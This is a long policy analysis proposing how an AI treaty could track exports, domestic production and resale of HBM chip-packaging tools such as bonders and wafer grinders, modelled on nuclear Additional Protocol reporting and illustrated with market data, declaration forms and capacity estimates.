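Critics have a stronger argument in the exemption for India, which obtained special access to nuclear trade in 2008 without joining the NPT. Yet NSG participants have refused membership to both India and Pakistan because neither has joined the treaty, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Countries that had accepted full safeguards could reasonably conclude that the rules depended partly on which country was seeking access.

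Many developing countries brought an Additional Protocol into force despite these objections. Governments can evidently distrust a suppliers' club and still report to an organisation they belong to. This is only moderate evidence that the same would hold for packaging tools, because many of those states export no listed nuclear equipment and give up little by agreeing to report such exports.

On balance, the supplier states could help write the list, but they should not run the verification. China would be more likely to report honestly if the treaty required the verification body to keep factory addresses and serial numbers from the officials who enforce export controls. This rule would protect only what China disclosed. South Korea would still know where Hanmi had shipped its bonders, and could tell Washington without any treaty.

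### Three ways to organise the suppliers

A closed suppliers' group would be the easiest to assemble. Using the TechInsights revenue figures that Hanmi publicised for the first three quarters of 2025, the shares of the four leading makers of HBM bonders add up as follows:

| Participating country | Companies | Share of HBM bonder revenue | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Hanmi and SEMES | 84.3% | 84.3% |
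| Japan | Yamaha Robotics | 5.6% | 89.9% |
| Singapore | ASMPT | 5.6% | 95.5% |

Three governments could therefore cover almost the whole market, and the Netherlands would add an important maker of hybrid bonders. The figures overstate how much of the trade would appear in export reports, because they include South Korean sales to South Korean factories. They also count revenue by company, and a company may ship machines from a country other than its own.

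The main weakness of a closed group is that the importing state has no reason to confirm what it received, so the group would have to trust the exporter's account. The founders might also have written the rules without China by the time it wanted to join. According to Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, a new member of that group must accept its guidelines in full and get the approval of every existing member. China eventually accepted such terms for nuclear exports, but it might not accept them from a group that had spent years denying it tools.

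Inviting China from the start would solve that problem, but if the group worked by consensus, China could block an entry for machines that its own factories wanted to import discreetly, and the United States could block one that burdened American toolmakers. Nuclear suppliers can usually reach consensus because most of them want to stop more states from getting nuclear weapons. Governments have no comparable agreement about who should be able to package AI chips.

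A second option is for the AI treaty to require every party to declare its exports of listed tools, as the Additional Protocol does for nuclear equipment. The treaty could also require importers to report. The same rules would then apply to a bonder going from Singapore to the United States and one going from South Korea to China. A party that later became a supplier would already have to report its exports, without applying to join a separate group.

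This is fairer and gives the verification body more to compare, but it depends on an AI treaty that doesn't exist. It would also give many governments of countries that have never made a bonder a say over the list. To address that, the parties could ask a technical committee from the supplier states to draft entries, but make the final decision themselves. The committee would do some of the NSG's work without deciding who could buy the machines.

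The third option is for a few supplier states to start reporting voluntarily. South Korea, Japan, Singapore and the Netherlands could agree on a short list and a common form, then record each export for a year or two. With no verification body to receive the reports, each government could keep its own records and publish only totals. The trial would show whether officials in the four countries classified the same machine in the same way, and they could fix any differences before anyone relied on the data.

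The volunteers might leave out their most sensitive sales. If the MATCH Act passed, a government that reported many bonders going to China might give Washington evidence that it had failed to align its controls. Toolmakers might also worry that rivals would use the reports to find their customers. A trial limited to exports among the four countries and the United States would avoid most of the first problem. It could still test the forms and product descriptions, but not whether China would report the same machines, which is the harder political question.

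| Arrangement | Who decides the list | Who receives reports | Main advantage | Main disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed suppliers' group | The suppliers | Other suppliers | Few governments need to agree | Importers have little reason to confirm deliveries |
| Treaty-wide duty | All treaty parties | The verification body | The same rules bind suppliers and buyers | It needs a treaty first |
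| Voluntary start | The volunteers | National authorities at first | It can begin before a treaty | Governments can leave out awkward sales |

The best sequence is probably a voluntary trial followed by a treaty-wide duty. Nuclear reporting developed in that order, and China would not have to join a suppliers' club. Keeping the trial separate from the MATCH Act negotiations would help. If the four governments first collected the records to meet US demands, they would find it harder to convince China later that the same form had a different purpose.

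## What a packaging-tool declaration would contain and how it would be matched

South Korea, Japan, Singapore and the Netherlands would have to agree on a form before they could try voluntary reporting. A form copied from Article 2.a.(ix), the Additional Protocol's rule on export reports, would show the verification body which factory was buying a bonder, but not how much the machine could produce, who handled it on the way, or where it went later.

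### The fields

No government appears to have drafted a declaration form for packaging tools. The hypothetical one below borrows from nuclear practice, US export paperwork and proposals for tracking AI chips.

| Field | Does Article 2.a.(ix) have it? | What the exporter would enter |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Partly, under "identity" | The maker's model name and the treaty's list entry |
| Serial number | Only in the IAEA's non-binding guidelines | The numbers of the machine and its bonding heads |
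| Quantity | Yes | One line per machine, with a total |
| Configuration | Only in the guidelines, which mention capacity and throughput | Number of bonding heads, accuracy, speed and paid upgrades |
| Exporter | No | The company that ships the machine, if it isn't the maker |
| Consignee | No | The company that takes delivery |
| Site of intended use | Yes | The user's name, street address and building |
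| Date | Yes | The planned date of export, then the actual one |
| Resale or relocation | No | Old and new owner, old and new address, date of the move |

The configuration matters because one company may sell different machines for the same job. Hanmi sold two HBM bonders, the Griffin and the Dragon, to suit different customers, and later added the Tiger, according to Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Launches 'Dual TC Bonder Tiger'*. A Korean broker's note, *TC본더 장비 24년이 시작* (2023), says Hanmi's dual design doubled the output of earlier bonders. Ten dual machines could therefore match the output of twenty older ones, and a form that gave only the quantity would not show this.

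It can also be unclear what counts as one machine. Applied Materials' *Kinex Integrated Die-to-Wafer Hybrid Bonding System* describes a modular system, developed with Besi, that combines bonding with cleaning, plasma treatment and measurement. If the Netherlands reported exporting a bonding module and the United States later reported exporting the complete system, the verification body might count the same bonder twice. To prevent this, exporters could declare the number of bonding modules, and the second exporter could cite the module's original serial number.

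The IAEA lets a state list several items of the same type on one line if they are going to the same destination, but each bonder should have its own line because the verification body may need to follow a single machine from a batch. This wouldn't be much work. According to TrendForce, Hanmi planned to raise capacity at its newest factory to 420 bonders a year, which would be 35 lines a month if it exported them all.

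A replica with the right label could pass a serial-number check. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly smuggled AI servers to China and left non-working replicas in their place, with makers' labels and serial-number stickers. Recording the serial numbers of the bonding heads as well would make a replica bonder harder to pass off, though not impossible.

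The exporter, the consignee and the user may be three different companies. A new bonder probably goes straight from its maker to the factory, but a used one may pass through a dealer, and a freight company or a subsidiary may take delivery. If the form named only the factory, officials would not know whom to ask about a machine that failed to arrive.

The resale and relocation field departs furthest from Article 2.a.(ix), which doesn't require states to report where equipment goes after delivery. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out a similar gap in US chip controls, which depend on checking the user and the use after the sale but don't provide a way to do it. US law does cover re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, but Avellar and Grunewald think that tracing chips after a foreign company has bought them may be impractical unless the governments involved agree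 to cooperate. An AI treaty could provide that agreement by requiring the importing state to report each move.

The Additional Protocol's rules for certain nuclear waste provide a model for such reports. Under Article 2.a.(viii), a state tells the IAEA every year which waste containing plutonium or highly enriched uranium has moved, if the IAEA no longer applies safeguards to it. The form has one column for the previous location and one for the new location. A yearly report would be too slow for bonders, but the same two columns would work.

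The record also has to account for a machine's disposal. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a broken or surplus AI chip counts as a working chip until the technical body certifies its destruction. The same rule for bonders would stop a state from explaining away a missing machine by saying it had been scrapped.

### From the toolmaker to the verification body

For a bonder leaving South Korea on 1 March 2027, the process might run as follows:

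1. By 15 February, the toolmaker sends the form to the South Korean government.
2. Officials compare it with the customs filing and any export licence, then pass it to the verification body.
3. After the bonder leaves, the toolmaker confirms the date or corrects it.
4. The buyer tells its own government that the bonder has arrived. By 15 April, that government reports all of its March imports without having seen South Korea's declaration.
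5. The factory adds the bonder to a register of the machines on its site, and its government sends the verification body an updated register every 90 days.
6. The verification body compares the three records by serial number.

The site register comes from Scher and colleagues, whose draft requires one for every large group of AI chips. It lists serial numbers where available and must be updated at least every 90 days. Bonders need a similar register because export records are cumulative. Avellar and Grunewald note that, for AI chips, US export filings show everything a company has shipped to a customer but not what the customer still has.

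Companies would need time to correct mistakes. Under the US *Report Handbook for Sites of IAEA-Selected Facilities*, a company has 30 calendar days to amend a report after finding an error, and 30 working days to answer a question about an import. Once similar deadlines had passed, the verification body could reasonably stop treating a gap as a late form.

The shared number in the UN's scheme for Iraq made matching easier, but it also let Iraq see which sales the inspectors knew about. Declarations for bonders could be matched by serial number without warning the importer, since the importer can read that number off the machine.

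### A matching example

In this invented example, a supplier state declares that it exported 40 thermocompression bonders to another state in one quarter. The importing state confirms 36, and the registers of its packaging plants list 34. The size of the order is realistic. In 2025, TrendForce relayed a Korean report that Micron had ordered about 50 of these bonders from Hanmi.

| Gap | Possible explanation | Record that would help to test it |
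|---|---|---|
| 4 exported but not confirmed | The bonders were still in transit when the quarter ended | Bill of lading, carrier's tracking data, warehouse receipt |
| | The seller cancelled or redirected the shipment | Corrected declaration, customs record in the other country |
| | The importer's officials think the model is not on the list | The maker's specification for the configuration sold |
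| | The two states count modules differently | Serial numbers of the bonding heads |
| | The importing state has hidden the bonders | The maker's installation and service records |
| 2 confirmed but on no site register | The bonders are in storage as spares | Warehouse inventory, the machines' own logs |
| | They have gone back to the maker for repair | Repair order, record of the return shipment |
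| | The buyer has sold them or moved them to another plant | Sales contract, relocation report |
| | They are running at an undeclared site | Service visits, orders for spare parts |

On the totals alone, an innocent explanation is more likely for both gaps, because exporters and importers of chemicals disagree on 70% of their larger transfers. Transit is the easiest explanation to test. If the carrier's records show that the four bonders left on 28 March and a warehouse signed for them on 6 April, they should appear in the importer's next report. If the warehouse instead signed for them on 20 March, they should have appeared in this one.

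The totals can also mislead. The serial numbers might show that 33 bonders appear in all three records, three were confirmed by the importer but are on no register, one is on a register although the importer never confirmed it, and the importing state has no record of the other three. The totals would still be 40, 36 and 34, which suggest that four bonders never arrived and two went missing afterwards. But the verification body would be looking for three bonders that went missing after arrival, instead of two.

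The toolmaker may have the most useful evidence. A machine that has to place chips to within a micrometre or two would probably be installed and calibrated by the maker's engineers, so the maker would have records of where it was first used. An importing state would find those records harder to falsify than its own. They become less useful as the buyer's staff learn to move and service the machine themselves.

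The machines also log their operation. *TCB Process Options to Achieve the Lowest Cost* (2016), a conference talk by the toolmaker K&S, describes using a bonder's logs to find out why it was slow. Applied Materials advertises software for Kinex that can trace individual chips. A log showing that a "spare" had bonded a million chips would be hard to explain innocently. An empty log would be weaker evidence that the machine had not been used, because the owner could have deleted the entries or replaced the computer.

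Scher and Thiergart include inventory audits among the checks inspectors could carry out at chip factories. An audit of a declared packaging plant could confirm that the 34 bonders were there but could not locate the other six.

### What a missing bonder could make

How much a missing bonder matters depends on what it could produce. A rough formula is:

**Stacks a year = bonders × chips bonded per hour × operating hours × availability × stack yield ÷ bonded chips per stack**

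Availability is the share of operating hours in which the machine is bonding, and stack yield is the share of finished stacks that work. Dividing the result by the number of stacks in each AI accelerator gives the number of accelerators the bonder could supply with memory.

The speed is the best-documented input. SemiAnalysis' *Advanced Packaging Part 3* gives roughly 500 to 1,000 chips an hour for an advanced thermocompression bonder. The K&S talk gives 1,236 an hour for a machine with two heads, or 1,726 if the head can pick up each chip at 150 °C instead of 80 °C. The temperature matters because heating and cooling the head took 71% of the time in K&S's example. The K&S figures come from a seller and describe older products, and tall HBM4 stacks may need slower work, so SemiAnalysis' lower range is a safer basis. The number of chips per stack comes from the HBM4 standard, which Eitan says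 allows 4 to 16.

| For one bonder | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips bonded per hour | 500 | 750 | 1,000 | SemiAnalysis; the middle is the midpoint |
| Operating hours a year | 8,760 | 8,760 | 8,760 | Assumption: the plant never closes |
| Availability | 50% | 70% | 90% | Assumption |
| Stack yield | 50% | 70% | 90% | Assumption |
| Bonded chips per stack | 16 | 12 | 8 | Chosen from the HBM4 range |
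| **Working stacks a year** | **68,000** | **268,000** | **887,000** | Result |
| Stacks per accelerator | 8 | 8 | 8 | Assumption |
| **Accelerators a year** | **8,600** | **34,000** | **111,000** | Result |

The high figure is about 13 times the low one, so the formula gives only an order of magnitude. The middle case may be too generous. If buyers worldwide bought about 130 HBM bonders in the first nine months of 2025, the middle case implies that those machines alone added capacity for 4.4 million accelerators a year. Koopmanschap and Barten count only 20.2 million AI chips in the world. Production is growing quickly, so that much new capacity is possible, but factories probably get less out of each bonder than the middle case assumes.

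Even the low case is large compared with the threshold Scher and colleagues propose for an AI treaty, which would require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. One bonder could stack the memory for 16 accelerators in about 16 hours in the low case and just over four hours in the middle case. In the middle case, the six bonders missing in the example could stack the memory for about 200,000 accelerators a year.

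A bonder can't reach these figures without enough silicon. In the middle case it would use 4.6 million memory chips a year, or about 9,200 wafers if we also assume 500 usable chips per wafer. That would be less than 1% of production for a state whose fabs made 100,000 HBM wafers a month, and inspectors might overlook it. A state that made few or no HBM wafers would find 9,200 of them much harder to obtain than the bonder. The state would also need tens of thousands of processors and another machine to mount the memory beside them.

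A missing bonder is therefore most alarming in a country that already makes HBM. Elsewhere, it could still be a sign that the state expected to get the wafers later.

### Monthly reports or notice before shipment

By the same formula, a bonder supplies memory for about 92 accelerators a day in the middle case. If its export report took the 149 days that the IAEA may wait for one, the bonder would supply memory for about 13,700 accelerators in that time, or between 3,500 and 45,000 across the range.

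This overstates the problem, since nobody can use a bonder on the day it leaves the toolmaker. If shipping and installation took 60 days, the middle-case figure would fall to about 8,200, which is still a lot of undetected production.

| Timetable | Longest wait after export | Accelerators one bonder could supply with no set-up time | With 60 days of set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly, with 60 days to report | 152 days | 14,000 | 8,500 |
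| Monthly, with 15 days to report | 46 days | 4,200 | None |
| Within a week of each export | 7 days | 640 | None |
| At least 14 days before export | None | None | None |

Monthly reports would remove most of the delay. They would usually arrive before the bonder was working, and companies would send the same total number of lines, in smaller batches. Governments would have less time to check each report, but they should manage with a few dozen machines a month.

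Notice before shipment would also let inspectors plan to tag the machine when it arrived. The Additional Protocol already requires advance notice to the IAEA in one case, 180 days before a state further processes certain nuclear waste. Scher and colleagues would require 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips, within a country or between countries, and the technical body would have to approve the move. A treaty could copy the 14-day notice period for bonders without giving the verification body a veto.

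Toolmakers should know about their shipments early enough to declare them. In September 2023, Hanmi disclosed two contracts, worth 41.6 billion and 59.6 billion won, to supply SK hynix with HBM bonders and other equipment. The disclosures named the buyer and the model, and the contracts ran for about seven months. These were domestic sales, but a foreign order would probably take about as long.

Early notice would also be more sensitive, because a leaked declaration could show a memory company's rivals how much capacity it was about to add. Delivery dates also slip, so some bonders would appear to be missing when they had not yet left the toolmaker.

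The best arrangement is probably 14 days' notice of each shipment, followed by a monthly list of what actually shipped. The monthly list would be enough for a voluntary trial, since no inspectors would be checking the machines on arrival.

### What customs statistics can add

Customs records may be of limited use for checking these declarations. Nearly all countries classify goods with the Harmonized System, in which a product has the same six-digit code everywhere and each country can add its own digits. Chipmaking machines have had their own heading, 8486, since 2007, but neither bonders nor thinning tools have their own six-digit code.

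| Code | What it covers | Packaging tools it probably includes |
|---|---|---|
| 8486.10 | Machines for making silicon ingots and wafers | Grinders, if officials treat thinning as making wafers |
| 8486.20 | Machines for making chips | Etchers, and grinders if officials treat thinning as making chips |
| 8486.40 | Machines for assembling chips, for making or repairing masks, and for handling wafers, chips and displays | Thermocompression and hybrid bonders |
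| 8486.90 | Parts and accessories | Replacement bonding heads |

Bonders fit best under tariff code 8486.40. USITC's *Chapter 84*, part of the US tariff schedule, includes machines for assembling chips in this group, along with equipment for photomasks and for moving wafers around a factory. The extra digits in longer codes don't narrow the group much. Japan Tariff Association's *HS Code 8486.40* shows no further divisions under Japan's export code, 8486.40-000. The longer code shared by Southeast Asian countries, listed on the Myanmar Trade Portal, covers machines that attach chips, as well as wire bonders, encapsulation equipment and automated wafer transport.

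Thinning tools are harder to classify. USITC's *Section XVI* lists wafer grinders and polishers among the machines that prepare blank wafers, which suggests 8486.10. But an HBM factory grinds wafers after their circuits are finished. TariffLens' *The tariff classification of an automatic dicing saw from Japan*, a US customs ruling from May 2026, puts a saw that cuts wafers into chips under 8486.20, partly because the cutting comes before assembly. Thinning comes before cutting, so the same reasoning would point to 8486.20 for grinders.

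Classification can be inconsistent even within one country, since the USITC's note counts dicing saws as assembly equipment. If Japan recorded a grinder under 8486.10 and the importing country recorded it under 8486.20, their trade data wouldn't match even though both governments had reported the machine honestly.

Japanese figures show how little the totals reveal about bonders. Moji Customs, a regional office in western Japan, reported that its ports sent 579 tonnes of goods under 8486.40 to China in 2024, worth 12.3 billion yen (about $82 million at that year's exchange rate). If bonders cost $2.7 million each, the shipments could have included anywhere from zero to 30. Grinders would be even harder to identify if they came under 8486.20, since the same ports exported 735 billion yen of goods under that code worldwide.

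Even if a code covered only bonders, officials couldn't tell how many machines were exported from the total value alone. According to TrendForce, a hybrid bonder costs more than 10 billion won, over twice the price of one of Hanmi's thermocompression bonders. Exports worth 40 billion won could therefore be ten thermocompression bonders at 4 billion won each, or at most three hybrid bonders. Japan records the number of items as well as their weight, which would help if the code were narrower.

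The totals can still expose a large error. If an importing state confirmed 40 bonders worth $108 million but its customs office had recorded only $20 million of goods from the supplier under 8486.40, either one of the figures would be wrong or officials would have recorded the bonders under another code. A high customs total would be much weaker evidence that bonders had arrived, because a country could import $108 million of wafer-handling equipment without buying a single bonder.

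Supplier states could improve the check by adding national digits to their customs codes for bonders and grinders. For grinders, a precedent is an old ruling by CBP, the US customs agency, that put wafer edge grinders under a code for machines that grind or polish semiconductor wafers. South Korea, Japan, Singapore and the Netherlands could create such codes without waiting for a change to the international system. The codes would separate bonders from wire bonders and transport equipment, but would not identify the tool's model.

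For the missing bonders in the example, individual customs entries would be more useful than published totals, because the invoice and packing list may give the model, serial number and consignee. This check would be only partly independent, since the toolmaker would normally supply the information for both the customs entry and the export declaration. The importing country's entry would be better evidence if the machine had cleared customs under its real description.

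## Tools that export declarations would miss

A bonder creates no export declaration or customs entry if it stays in the country where it was made, or if a factory installed it before the treaty began. A verification body that relied only on export reports could match every one and still know little about a state that makes its own tools.

### Tools made and used in the same country

The largest gap of this kind is currently in South Korea. SK hynix and Samsung together took 83% of world HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures in Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). South Korean toolmakers had about 84% of HBM bonder revenue in early 2025. At that share, if the world bought about 175 bonders that year, roughly 147 were South Korean. Micron reportedly ordered about 50 from Hanmi, so up to 97,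 or 55% of the world total, may never have left the country.

The Chinese gap is smaller but would probably worry other parties more, because outsiders know less about China's factories and its government wants to replace foreign tools.

China has only just started to make advanced HBM. In October 2026, Reuters reported that ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), the country's largest maker of ordinary memory, expected to begin limited production of HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, within two months. Only 20% to 30% of its chips met specifications, compared with about 70% at SK hynix, and in tests they performed more like the older HBM3. Alibaba's chip unit and Cambricon, another Chinese designer of AI chips, were already evaluating the memory and could use it in products in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. Downing (2026) writes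 in *China's memory giants have a record year* that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume as of late November.

Low yields make a factory easier to detect if it imports its tools, because it needs more of them. If CXMT's 25% yield figure applies to finished stacks, CXMT needs 2.8 times as many bonders as SK hynix for the same output. Export reports would not include any of those extra bonders that CXMT bought in China.

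Downing reports that Huawei ships its own HBM, whose manufacturer is unnamed. The public doesn't know which factory thinned and stacked that memory or who made the machines it used. Export declarations would help answer this only if the machines were imported after reporting began.

Chinese thermocompression bonders seem to be at an early stage. PrecisioNext, a Chinese toolmaker, said in a statement carried by Photonics Online (2025) that it had done prototyping work for more than ten customers and that its newest bonder suited HBM, among other products. Prototyping is still far from mass-producing memory. Another Chinese company, iSABers, sells both thermocompression and hybrid bonders, according to TrendForce. The four leading foreign makers took 95.5% of HBM bonder revenue in the first three quarters of 2025, which left about $16 million for everyone else, or the price of six ASMPT machines.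 Chinese companies sold at most that much, unless the analysts missed some of their sales.

Chinese toolmakers start less far behind in hybrid bonders, since the whole industry is still moving to them. Naura's machine for placing individual chips was among the first in China to pass process tests at a customer, according to TrendForce's *Naura Reportedly Unveils Hybrid Bonding Tool at SEMICON China* (2026). Maxwell, another Chinese toolmaker, says its hybrid bonders can also be used for HBM (TrendForce's *HBM Etching Equipment Said to Enter a Super Cycle* (2026)). However, Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* could not establish whether Chinese HBM tools had entered mass production at companies like CXMT.

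The best figures are for thinning tools, because Hwatsing, a Chinese company known for wafer-polishing machines, is raising money on the stock market. In its reply to questions from the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026), Hwatsing says it has shipped more than 20 thinning machines, had 39 on order at the end of May, and can build about 72 a year. It plans a new site in Shanghai with room for 30 more, and expects to ship over 120 a year once the site is finished. Its customers include leading Chinese memory makers and packaging companies.

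Hwatsing earned 121 million yuan from thinning and related machines in 2025, equal to 4% of the roughly 3 billion yuan ($420 million) that Chinese buyers spent on thinning equipment. The company says only two Japanese firms, Disco and Tokyo Seimitsu, sell more in China, so Japanese export reports would have covered much of the Chinese market that year. Hwatsing's share is likely to rise. Its orders in May were worth 603 million yuan, or 12% of the 5 billion yuan it expects the market to reach in 2026, although some are for other kinds of machine and it may deliver some later.

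Chinese companies are stronger in etching. Their share of the world market for dry etchers, which remove material with reactive gases, rose by eight percentage points from 2019 to 2024, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. TrendForce lists deep silicon etchers among the tools Naura can supply for HBM. Listing only the etchers that expose through-silicon vias therefore has a drawback, because etching is the part of the thinning process where China probably depends least on imports.

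### Whether export restrictions speed up substitution

If restrictions push Chinese factories towards Chinese tools, export declarations will cover fewer of the tools those factories use. The most direct evidence of such a shift comes from people who told Reuters that Samsung and SK hynix began testing etchers from the Chinese toolmaker AMEC about two years ago, for possible use in their Chinese plants, as a hedge against tighter US controls. Both companies deny it. TrendForce's *U.S. Export Curbs Backfire?* (2026) explains that the United States had let the plants import controlled American tools without individual licences, but withdrew that permission in 2025 and replaced it with annual licences.

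The same controls can also push companies away from Chinese tools. TrendForce cites a South Korean report that Samsung and SK hynix are replacing some Chinese-made equipment elsewhere because they fear further US rules. Restrictions may split the market, with more Chinese tools inside China and fewer outside. This would hurt a declaration scheme, because the tools would stay in the country where the verification body most needed to find them.

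Chinese toolmakers' revenues are harder to interpret. Naura, AMEC and two other Chinese toolmakers had record revenues in 2025, but Chinese factories were also importing record volumes of American-branded tools through Singapore and Malaysia, according to a Nikkei Asia analysis reported by Tom's Hardware in *Chinese fabs import record volumes of US chipmaking equipment*. In a market growing this fast, domestic makers can sell more without displacing imports.

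The Chinese government also funds substitution directly. In September 2025, its national chip fund invested up to 450 million yuan in a subsidiary of the toolmaker Piotech that specialises in hybrid bonders and similar machines (TrendForce's *Multi-Billion Boost Powers China's 2025 Chip Equipment Drive* (2025)). The investment came nine months after the United States tightened its controls on HBM, but China's policy of supporting domestic toolmakers predates them. Hwatsing's progress also suggests that restrictions aren't the only cause of substitution. It won its first volume orders for thinning machines in 2025, although US rules barely restrict grinders and the market leaders are Japanese. Its customers may have feared future restrictions or preferred its prices.

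In May 2025, TrendForce's *Hanmi Semiconductor Rumored to Halt TC Bonder Exports to China* (2025) relayed an unconfirmed Chinese press report that Hanmi had told its Chinese customers it would stop shipping thermocompression bonders, which went further than the law required. Hanmi was still marketing in China ten months later, when it showed a new bonder at a Shanghai trade fair, although this doesn't prove that it was selling HBM machines there. The May 2025 report also said that China's leading memory maker had begun mass-producing HBM2 in late 2024, which is hard to reconcile with Downing's finding two years later.

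Restrictions probably do speed up substitution, but nobody has measured by how much, and some of it would have happened anyway. If supplier states refuse to sell bonders, China can make less HBM for the next few years. If they sell and declare them, China can make more, but a verification body would know where much of the equipment was. Selling and declaring loses much of its value once Chinese bonders are good enough to replace imports, so export declarations would reveal more about China if they began soon.

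### Annex I and a version for toolmakers

The Additional Protocol covers domestic production in Annex I, which lists 15 activities that a state must declare even if nothing crosses a border. Most involve making equipment or materials for the nuclear fuel cycle, such as centrifuge rotor tubes, reactor control rods and nuclear-grade graphite. Under Article 2.a.(iv), the state describes the scale of operations at each location every year. Mayhew explains that the list covers chokepoints on the routes to weapons material.

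Goodman and Stern point out that the definitions of all but one of the Annex I activities refer to items in Annex II. A company that exports rotor tubes appears in its government's export reports, and one that makes them for a domestic centrifuge plant appears in the annual declaration. The IAEA uses these declarations to estimate what a country could produce and to check that its industry serves only the nuclear programme it has declared.

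Annex I doesn't require states to declare who bought the rotor tubes. This matters less in the nuclear case because any sizeable centrifuge plant should itself be under safeguards. A bonder could go to any of a country's packaging plants, most of which have nothing to do with AI, so a treaty would need to require tracking each machine to its buyer.

| | Annex I | Possible version for packaging tools |
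|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Sites that carry out any of 15 activities | Sites that build listed tools or their key parts |
| Frequency | Yearly | Quarterly |
| Output | Scale of operations | Number of machines, with models and serial numbers |
| Domestic buyers | None | Name and address for each machine |
| Unsold machines | None | Stock at the start and end of the period |

With these figures, the verification body could check a toolmaker's accounts much as an auditor checks a warehouse:

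**Closing stock = opening stock + machines built − domestic deliveries − exports − machines scrapped**

If a toolmaker starts the year with 6 bonders, builds 72, delivers 60 at home, exports 5 and scraps 1, it should have 12 left. A count of 9 would mean 3 had left without a record. The body could also compare the 60 domestic deliveries with the registers of the plants that received them.

Much of this information is less secret than it sounds. Hwatsing's reply to the stock exchange gives the number of thinning machines on order, the maximum number the company can build in a year, and the city where it builds them, which is about what Annex I would require. The reply omits how many machines each customer received. A company could also stop publishing such details if it left the stock market or its government told it to.

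The filing also shows why a treaty should require declarations of output rather than capacity. Hwatsing says it has no fixed production lines. Its work is mainly assembly and testing, and it can rearrange staff and floor space to suit its orders, so it has no firm capacity figure to report. A secret shop doing this work might look like any other clean industrial building, but its suppliers could be easier to find. Hwatsing plans to develop more of its own key parts and replace some with Chinese versions, which suggests that it still buys some abroad. Until Chinese parts replace the foreign ones, export declarations for precision stages and bonding heads could give some idea of how many machines a domestic toolmaker is building.

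China would have to accept more obligations than it does under its limited Additional Protocol. South Korea and Japan already make full nuclear declarations, so their officials would be familiar with the idea, though their toolmakers might not be.

### Tools installed before reporting began

On the day a treaty started, export declarations would cover none of the machines already in use, and it would take years for new sales to outnumber them. If 1,000 listed bonders were in use worldwide at the start, makers sold another 300 a year, and no machine ever retired, the results would be:

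| Years of complete reporting | Bonders in use | Bonders with a declaration | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,300 | 300 | 23% |
| 3 | 1,900 | 900 | 47% |
| 5 | 2,500 | 1,500 | 60% |
| 10 | 4,000 | 3,000 | 75% |

The real starting number is uncertain. Sales were about 175 machines a year in 2025 and have probably grown, so the HBM industry alone may have several hundred fairly recent ones. A broad list that included bonders for ordinary processors would start with many more.

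A one-time inventory would close most of this gap. Each state would list every installed or stored machine, with its serial number, maker and address. Supplier states would hand over their toolmakers' past sales records, and the verification body would compare the two. For example, if the records showed 120 bonders sold to a country since 2018, and the country listed 104 and proved that 9 had been scrapped, the body would have 7 to look for. UN inspectors in Iraq used suppliers' records in a similar way.

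This check is weakest for domestic tools, because the government that prepares the inventory can also pressure the toolmaker whose records would reveal a false one. The annual accounts of Chinese toolmakers might help a little. If a listed company had told investors that it shipped 40 bonders, its government could not easily declare that the company had built only 25.

A government that planned to cheat could also buy extra machines while the treaty was still under negotiation, then leave them out of its declared inventory. To put a late rush of purchases on record, negotiators could agree at the outset that the sales records would run up to the day reporting began. A hidden bonder that needs its maker's parts and engineers would also get harder to keep running in secret as it aged, although a state with a capable toolmaker of its own might not need outside help for long.

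### Second-hand sales and relocation

The second-hand market is the hardest gap to measure, because market-share figures count only new machines and owners have little reason to publicise what they sell. The supply of used bonders is likely to grow as memory makers move to HBM4 and then to hybrid bonding, since machines that are no longer accurate enough for the newest stacks can still make older ones. If a tenth of 1,000 installed bonders were resold each year, that would be 100 machines, a third as many as the 300 new ones in the example above.

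A resale abroad is an export and would require a declaration, but the seller may be a dealer or a bankrupt packaging contractor that its government has never dealt with. A resale within the country would not require one, because nothing is exported. Relocation reports would cover both cases if whoever held the machine had to file them and dealers had to register before trading in such machines. Toolmakers could add a check by reporting any machine that their engineers found at an unexpected address.

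A machine can also change owners without moving. In 2016, the American chip designer AMD sold 85% stakes in its two packaging plants, in Suzhou in China and Penang in Malaysia, to affiliates of the Chinese company Tongfu for about $371 million. *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Wilcox, 2026) reports that China's national chip fund supplied roughly three-quarters of the money. Export declarations would have missed the sale because the equipment stayed in place, but a site register would at least have shown the change of owner.

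The sale also came with a permanent licence to use AMD's packaging technology at both plants for any customer. Wilcox argues that export controls can't restrict knowledge a company has already transferred. Export declarations for machines can't reveal it either. The licence covers the foundations of advanced packaging rather than HBM stacking, and no public filing shows that Tongfu has used it for customers other than AMD. Still, a state can acquire much of what it needs to package chips without importing a machine.

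### Suppliers outside the treaty

Judging by the 2025 figures, suppliers outside the treaty would have less than 5% of the HBM bonder market if South Korea, Japan and Singapore all joined, but almost 90% if South Korea stayed out. For new machines, the gap therefore depends on a few governments and on where companies build and ship their tools. The American-branded machines that reach China through Singapore and Malaysia would be missing from US export reports, so a treaty would need Malaysia to report too, even though no leading bonder maker is Malaysian.

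Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who led much of Pakistan's uranium enrichment work, ran the best-known network supplying nuclear technology outside the reporting system. From the late 1980s, he and his associates sold centrifuge designs and equipment to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Pakistan was outside the NPT and had no Additional Protocol, so it had no duty to tell the IAEA what was leaving its laboratories.

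Libya wanted 10,000 centrifuges, and the network ordered many of the parts from private companies in other countries. A Malaysian engineering firm, Scomi Precision Engineering, machined components and shipped them to Dubai. Scomi later said it had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Neither Malaysia nor the United Arab Emirates had an Additional Protocol in force at the time. American and British intelligence followed the trade, and in October 2003 the authorities diverted the ship BBC China to Italy and removed centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya renounced its weapons programme that December.

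Additional Protocols in more countries would have helped only in part. The network also used workshops in Turkey, which had brought its protocol into force in 2001. A government can't report a sale if the company has lied about what it is selling or who will use it.

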